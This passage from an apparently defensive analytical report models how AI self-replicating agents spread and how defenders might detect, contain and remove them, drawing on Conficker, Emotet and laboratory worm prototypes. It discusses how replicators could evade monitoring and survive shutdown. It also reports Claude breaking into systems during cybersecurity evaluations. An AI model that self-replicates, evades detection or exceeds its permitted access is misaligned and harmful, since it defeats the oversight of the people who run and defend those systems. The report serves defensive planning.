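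The laboratory worms raise a more basic problem for the study. The respondents largely agreed with Halstead and Righetti that the shortage of elite exploits is the main obstacle to destructive worms, but the Toronto worm spread through ordinary flaws and careless settings. Halstead and Righetti had noted that such adaptable worms might become dangerous before AI could write elite exploits, and had left them for others to study. However, the Toronto worm spread far more slowly than WannaCry, even on a small, undefended network. A replicator may therefore be easier to build than the worms in the survey but slower to do damage, and we cannot tell from the survey's figures which difference matters more.

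## Detecting, containing and removing a well-designed replicator

The damage a slow replicator does depends largely on how soon defenders notice it and how fast they remove its copies. No published experiment has measured either for an AI worm, but a simple model can show how fast removal would have to be, and past clean-ups give some idea of what defenders achieve in practice.

### A simple model of spread and removal

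Early in an outbreak, a replicator has plenty of machines to infect, so every copy can produce more. Let *b* be the number of new copies that each copy produces per day, and *d* the daily removal rate per copy. The population grows at the rate *b* − *d*, so *N* copies become *N* × e^((*b* − *d*)*t*) after *t* days. The population shrinks once *d* exceeds *b*.

Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time measured in days. If the copies double every three days when nobody removes them, *b* is ln 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.23 a day. Growing from 100 copies to a million, a 10,000-fold increase, would then take ln 10,000 ÷ 0.23, or about 40 days.

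| Removal rate per day | Growth rate per day | What happens to 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.23 | A million after 40 days |
| 5% | +0.18 | A million after 51 days |
| 15% | +0.08 | A million after 114 days |
| 20% | +0.03 | A million after 297 days |
| 23% | About 0 | The number stays roughly the same |
| 30% | −0.07 | The number halves every 10 days |
| 50% | −0.27 | The number halves every 2.6 days |

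The first 15 percentage points of removal gain defenders 74 days, and the next five gain them another 183. A modest improvement therefore matters most when defenders are already close to the threshold. (The model applies removal continuously. A continuous rate of 23% clears about 21% of a fixed group of machines in one day, which is the share that the formula in the opening section gives for a three-day doubling time.)

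Very small outbreaks can also die out by chance. If removal and copying happen at random at these rates, the chance that *n* starting copies and all their descendants eventually disappear is (*d*/*b*)^*n*. At a removal rate of 15%, that is about 65% for one copy and 1% for ten. An accidental release may well end this way, but defenders cannot expect this if a capable builder starts with a hundred copies.

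### Where the model fails

The model assumes an unlimited supply of machines. In reality, *b* falls as the easy targets run out, so the population levels off. This helps defenders only after the replicator has reached many of the machines it can infect.

Reinfection makes the defenders' job harder. Guan and colleagues designed the Toronto worm so that surviving copies could attack cleaned machines again. If cleaned machines remain vulnerable, the replicator's population settles at 1 − *d*/*b* of the machines it can reach, where *d* is the removal rate and *b* is the replication rate. At a removal rate of 15%, it occupies about 35% of them indefinitely. If defenders also fix the weakness that let the replicator in, each clean-up permanently reduces the number of targets and the outbreak eventually ends.

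The replicator also spreads before defenders discover it. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. In that time, 100 copies would become about 1,000, and in 30 days they would become about 100,000. In the model, clean-up takes less than twice as long after 30 days as after ten, because defenders remove the same share of copies each day. But removing half of 100,000 copies in a day takes a hundred times as much work as removing half of 1,000.

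Real defenders have limited staff, so a fixed number of removals per day may be more realistic than a fixed share. If they can clean 1,000 machines a day and *b* is 0.23, they can shrink a population of up to about 4,300 copies, but a larger one will keep growing. A replicator that starts with 100 copies passes that size after about 16 days. A team that starts on day 10 can therefore eliminate it, but one that starts on day 20 can't unless it finds more staff or a method that cleans many machines at once.

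An average removal rate can mislead too. If 900 of 1,000 copies are on well-monitored networks where defenders remove 50% a day, and the other 100 are on neglected machines where they remove 1% a day, the average is 45%, far above the threshold. If each group spreads only among machines of its own kind, the total falls to about 540 after five days, which looks like success. By day 10 it is back to about 970, nearly all on neglected machines, and by day 20 it exceeds 8,000.

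### Points where defenders can act

Defenders can raise the removal rate or lower the rate of new copies, *b*. At a removal rate of 15%, halving *b* would turn growth of 8% a day into a decline of 3%. The table compares the main ways of doing either.

| Point of intervention | Replicators it reaches | Does it depend on the builder's mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Any replicator on a monitored network | Partly, since careless designs are noisier, but every replicator has to contact new machines |
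| Computing load | Weight-carrying replicators, and the GPU machines of a hybrid | Mostly not, because running a model always uses hardware |
| Hosting companies | Replicators on rented servers | Partly, because the company has to recognise them |
| Providers of hosted models | Scaffold-only replicators that call those models | Not once the provider recognises them, but the builder may not use a hosted model |
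| Payments | Replicators that buy resources or earn money | Partly, because some forms of payment are easier to stop |
| Device makers | Replicators on household devices | No |
| Patching and better settings | Any replicator that breaks into machines | No |
| Flaws in the replicator's own software | Any replicator that has them | Entirely |

#### Networks and computing load

The Toronto prototype behaved in consistent ways that network monitoring could detect, such as trying the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues warn that these patterns are specific to their prototype and that a future attacker could direct the same AI reasoning towards avoiding detection. *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, by analysts at the market research company Forrester, concludes that the prototype would probably have been easy to detect in a real company because it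 was slow and did little to hide, and adds that security software could have noticed its many failed attacks.

Some detection methods work even if the replicator's builder made no mistakes. Forrester recommends deception technology, which means decoy machines that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. If 5% of the machines on a network are decoys and a copy tries 20 machines at random, it has a 64% chance of contacting at least one decoy. This requires that the copy cannot tell decoys from real machines.

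Dividing a network into sections lowers *b* because each copy can reach fewer machines. The Toronto network had no such divisions, and Guan and colleagues expect that even basic ones would have substantially limited the worm. They also recommend "zero-trust" designs, in which a machine must prove its identity for every request, even after it has joined the network.

Monitoring GPU load is useful mainly against replicators that run their own model. A scaffold-only copy uses so little computing power that its load would reveal almost nothing. Data centres already monitor GPU load closely, but offices often do not, and Forrester warns that a replicator could also misuse the new desktop computers that companies buy to run AI locally.

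#### Hosting companies and model providers

A hosting company can shut down a server within minutes once it knows what is running there. Finding the server is harder because, as *Personality Self-Replicators* points out, a scaffold-only replicator that does no visible harm looks like any other web application that calls a language model. The essay recommends that hosting companies plan how to find servers that call models frequently and then check those for dangerous characteristics.

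False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a company rents out a million servers, of which 100 run a replicator, and has a test that flags 99% of replicators and 1% of everything else. It would flag about 10,100 servers, of which only 99 would contain a copy. Staff would have to investigate about a hundred servers for each copy they found, and many of those servers would be running legitimate agents. A hosting company also can't do anything about copies on infected computers that belong to someone else.

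Providers of hosted models have a better view because they see the requests themselves. Anthropic first noticed suspicious activity in the Chinese state-sponsored operation in mid-September 2025, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the company then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, and notified the affected organisations. Ten days is quick for an investigation, but a replicator population that doubles every three days would grow about tenfold in that time if the bans did not slow it.

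A company can keep complete records and still miss an incident if it doesn't examine all of them. Anthropic relied on an AI agent for the search that found three break-ins in its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. The agent missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found these transcripts and, among them, a fourth incident from January. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Nobody had been looking for the incident before the summer, so the seven-month delay provides little evidence about how well live monitoring works.

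A provider that bans an account can disable every copy using it, wherever those copies are. This could push the daily removal rate close to 100%, which no machine-by-machine clean-up can match. But a ban by one company might only interrupt agents that can switch providers, and it does not affect a replicator that runs its own open-weight model.

#### Payments, devices and the replicator's own flaws

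Banks and card companies can cut off a replicator that pays for its servers. The same essay describes cryptocurrency as harder to stop, because agents might move to new tokens faster than anyone could shut down the old ones. It suggests stricter identity checks when the customer seems to be an agent. These measures have little effect on a replicator that steals its computing power, but they can still help investigators, since a payment for the first machines may lead to the builder.

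The makers of household devices could reach millions of machines at once with an update, but many of the cheapest devices come from companies that rarely issue updates. Claremont Graduate University's *BADBOX 2.0 Case Study* (2025) describes a botnet (a group of infected machines under one operator's control) of more than 10 million home devices, the largest known botnet of internet-connected TVs. Google and three security organisations uncovered it, and Google sued its operators in New York in July 2025.

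BADBOX 2.0 ran on the kind of device that Zhou and Freeman tested, although it was not a replicator and did not need AI. It shows that criminals can control enormous numbers of such devices without most of the owners noticing. A lawsuit can take away the operators' servers and money, but it doesn't clean the devices. Stopping a replicator that needs neither servers nor money would require cleaning the devices.

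Defenders might also find a flaw in the replicator that lets them switch it off, as Marcus Hutchins did with WannaCry. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that researchers found many security holes in the OpenClaw agent framework, although its developers were fixing them quickly. Even a well-tested replicator will probably have some flaws, because all complex software does, but defenders cannot count on finding one in time.

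### Patching against a worm with many ways in

Updates stopped earlier worms because each worm depended on one or a few flaws. Microsoft released the update that blocked WannaCry 59 days before the worm appeared, and the update that blocked Conficker about a month before that worm appeared.

In 2026 the time between publication of a flaw and a working attack can be much shorter. According to Guan and colleagues, the Toronto prototype could exploit newly published flaws within hours. Claude Mythos produced its first exploit for a recent Windows flaw 31 minutes after the fix became available. The security company Sophos says its research on AI-accelerated attacks shows attack tools arriving in days rather than weeks.

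Organisations install fixes far more slowly. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws that attackers were already exploiting in equipment at the edge of company networks, such as firewalls. Organisations fully fixed about 54% of them during the year, and the median fix took 32 days. A replicator with a three-day doubling time could grow about 1,600-fold in that time if it had enough targets. AI may well have since shortened the time needed to write and test a fix, but many organisations still have to schedule the installation, restart important machines and check that nothing has broken.

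A good patching record also gives less protection against a replicator that can exploit many flaws. Suppose each machine has several independent weaknesses, and its owner fixes each with the same probability.

| Share of weaknesses fixed | Machines open to a worm that needs one particular flaw | Machines open to a worm that can use any of two | Machines open to a worm that can use any of five |
|---|---|---|---|
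| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 41% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 5% |

An organisation that fixes 90% of its weaknesses is well protected against an ordinary worm but leaves 41% of its machines open to one that can use any of five flaws. The comparison between the last two columns supports another recommendation by Guan and colleagues, to remove software that a machine does not need. This leaves fewer ways in and fewer programs to update.

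Updates cannot fix some weaknesses, such as reused passwords. Forrester's figures show that the Toronto worm succeeded about as often against general weaknesses, such as poor settings, as against published software flaws. Old systems may also have no manufacturer left to support them. For these, Forrester suggests "virtual patching", which blocks an attack before it reaches the vulnerable machine.

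Patching is still useful. The Toronto worm used no undisclosed flaws, and Guan and colleagues note that most real attacks do not either. Faster patching lowers *b* for every kind of replicator that breaks into machines, whether or not anyone has detected an outbreak. However, patching alone is no longer enough to end an outbreak, because closing one route leaves others open.

### What happened to Conficker and Emotet

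Conficker appeared in November 2008 and reached about 10 million computers. In February 2009 Microsoft, other technology companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group. The worm looked for instructions at web addresses that changed every day, and the group registered or blocked those addresses before the worm's creators could use them. The creators responded with a version that used 50,000 possible addresses a day instead of 250, spread over more than a hundred national and other domains. The group persuaded the managers of those domains to cooperate and largely kept the creators from controlling the infected computers.

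It was much less successful at cleaning the computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected after six years, although the attackers had abandoned the worm. The paper compared countries and found no visible effect from national centres set up to help people clean their machines.

Conficker's fall from 10 million infected computers to one million in six years is an average net decline of about 0.1% a day. To stop a replicator that doubles every three days, defenders would need a removal rate about 200 times as high. This comparison somewhat understates how fast defenders could act, because an infected computer that receives no instructions does little harm, and its owner would clean it up faster if the worm were still dangerous. Even so, Conficker shows how long copies can survive on machines that nobody looks after.

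Emotet was criminal malware that spread mainly through email and sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. The US Department of Justice counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests. They then used the servers to send infected computers an update that removed the malware on 25 April 2021.

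This was an unusually complete clean-up, yet Emotet returned in November 2021, less than ten months after the raids. By March 2022, the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 newly infected computers. The police had removed the copies but had not caught everyone who could rebuild the system. Other criminals with access to infected computers helped distribute the new version.

Conficker's defenders cut off its authors but left the copies in place. Emotet's defenders removed most of the copies, but people able to start again remained. In both cases, the defenders' best tool was the connection between the malware and its operators. An AI replicator might not need that connection, since each copy can make its own decisions. Cutting it off from its builder, which was enough to disarm Conficker, would then not disarm it.

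Most builders would probably still want a connection to the replicator. An intelligence agency has to collect the documents its copies steal, and a criminal group has to collect the money. The builder may also want to send corrections or stop the copies. Defenders can find, block or take over any such channel. Giving up the connection makes the replicator harder to remove, but it also defeats most purposes for building one, other than destruction or spread for its own sake.

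### Could anyone shut down dispersed copies?

Zhou and Freeman think defenders would struggle to stop a replicator running on cheap devices, because no single switch would turn off all the copies. Guan and colleagues argue much the same about their own worm. Others compare dispersed replicators to hacker networks and insurgent groups, which have often survived determined efforts to eliminate them. If hundreds of separate groups of copies each handled its own security, finding one would not necessarily reveal the rest.

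The opposing view is that a large population of AI agents would be too big, noisy and expensive to stay hidden. Rohlf lists several reasons why internet-wide worms became rarer: better detection, organised efforts to neutralise outbreaks, faster patching, a less uniform internet, and attackers who preferred stealth to a worm's noisy, repetitive behaviour. An adaptive replicator can work out a different attack for each machine, so faster patching would be less effective against it and the variety of machines would do little to stop it. This adaptability does not weaken the arguments from detection and organised defence.

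Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, the software executive who criticised the Anthropic study, as telling researchers to "stop confusing speculative scenarios with demonstrated capabilities". Neither worm faced defenders, so whether they could shut such a system down is untested. Disconnecting one server would have stopped the Anthropic worm. The Toronto group designed its worm to survive the loss of some machines, but its main experiment did not include any attempt to remove them.

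The sceptics' argument from model size applies to the strongest models but not to small ones. Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a 5-trillion-parameter model would take up 2.5 terabytes, about 190 times as much as the model that Anthropic's researchers ran on TV boxes. It could run only in data centres, whose owners can turn off the power. A replicator could spread smaller models widely, and these would attract less attention but make more mistakes.

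The argument that noise will expose a replicator depends on how many copies exist. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of being noticed on any given day. Over 30 days, the chance that somebody notices at least one copy is 26% with ten copies and 95% with 100. With 1,000 copies, discovery is practically certain. A small, quiet outbreak might therefore stay hidden, though a large one would almost surely become known.

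Detecting one copy only begins the clean-up, but it gives defenders a sample to study. If the copies behave alike, as Anthropic's experiments with several agents suggest they often do, the sample may help defenders find the others. Forrester's analysts worry about the opposite case, in which attackers use AI to produce unfamiliar software faster than human experts can analyse it.

Much of the disagreement arises because "shut down" can mean removing every copy or making the surviving copies nearly harmless. The Conficker worm is good evidence that defenders may never remove the last copy, even after its authors have given up. It is also evidence that defenders can make millions of surviving copies nearly harmless. Cutting off the builder would not be enough to do the same to an AI replicator, so defenders would have to keep the number of copies small.

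Current evidence suggests that defenders probably could not completely remove a well-designed replicator that carries its own weights and has reached poorly maintained machines. Keeping it from growing to millions of copies seems more feasible, particularly if it spreads as slowly as the laboratory versions did. The main unknown is how quickly defenders could keep removing copies, and better evidence on this would do more to resolve the dispute than another demonstration of spread.

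### Preparing for an outbreak

The growth model supports the advice in *Personality Self-Replicators* to plan early. If the number of copies doubles every three days, it grows by 26% with each day of delay, and by a factor of 128 during three weeks of discussion about who has the authority to act.

A useful plan would settle in advance whom hosting companies, model providers and banks should contact, what evidence justifies suspending a customer, and who pays if the suspicion is wrong. Governments also need a quick way to request action abroad. Palisade's experimental chain crossed four countries in less than three hours, and the raids on Emotet required cooperation among eight countries.

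Monitoring should start before a replicator appears. The essay proposes testing whether agents can set up their own hosting, keep themselves running there for a week and create further copies, and measuring separately how often they try. Forrester advises companies to record which agents they run, what tools and data each can use and whose permissions it has, and to remove any agent they cannot monitor. A company with such a list can recognise an unfamiliar agent on its network much sooner, although the list does not help with machines outside the company.

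Sophos advises organisations to design systems that contain break-ins and to rehearse a response that runs at machine speed, which in practice means letting software disconnect a suspicious machine without waiting for a person. Automatic responses are also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, nearly as many as Conficker infected. An attacker might also try to trigger the response, so hospitals and power companies would need exceptions or a quick way to reconnect.

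AI can help most with work that defenders already know how to do but never finish. Guan and colleagues suggest using it to search an organisation's network for weaknesses, check automatically that fixes work, and predict how long each fix will take. Rohlf expected in 2024 that AI would help defenders considerably and attackers only marginally. It now seems to help attackers more than Rohlf expected, but defenders still have one advantage in that they can examine their own machines openly and with full access, while a replicator has to work from outside.

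Rohlf also suggests building models that identify themselves to other computers or let those computers limit what the models can do. These features could help with accidents and careless builders, and would make honest agents easier to tell from suspicious ones. However, a capable builder would remove them.

A more drastic idea is to release defensive replicators that hunt harmful ones, as immune cells hunt bacteria. But immune cells have a privileged position in the body, and a defensive replicator would have none on other people's computers. While it put resources into useful work, its rivals could put theirs into spreading, and its copies might change in harmful ways. The Welchia worm was a crude version of this idea. In August 2003 it spread across the internet, deleted the Blaster worm from the computers it reached and tried to install Microsoft's fix. It generated so much traffic that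 it disrupted networks, including some belonging to the US Navy.
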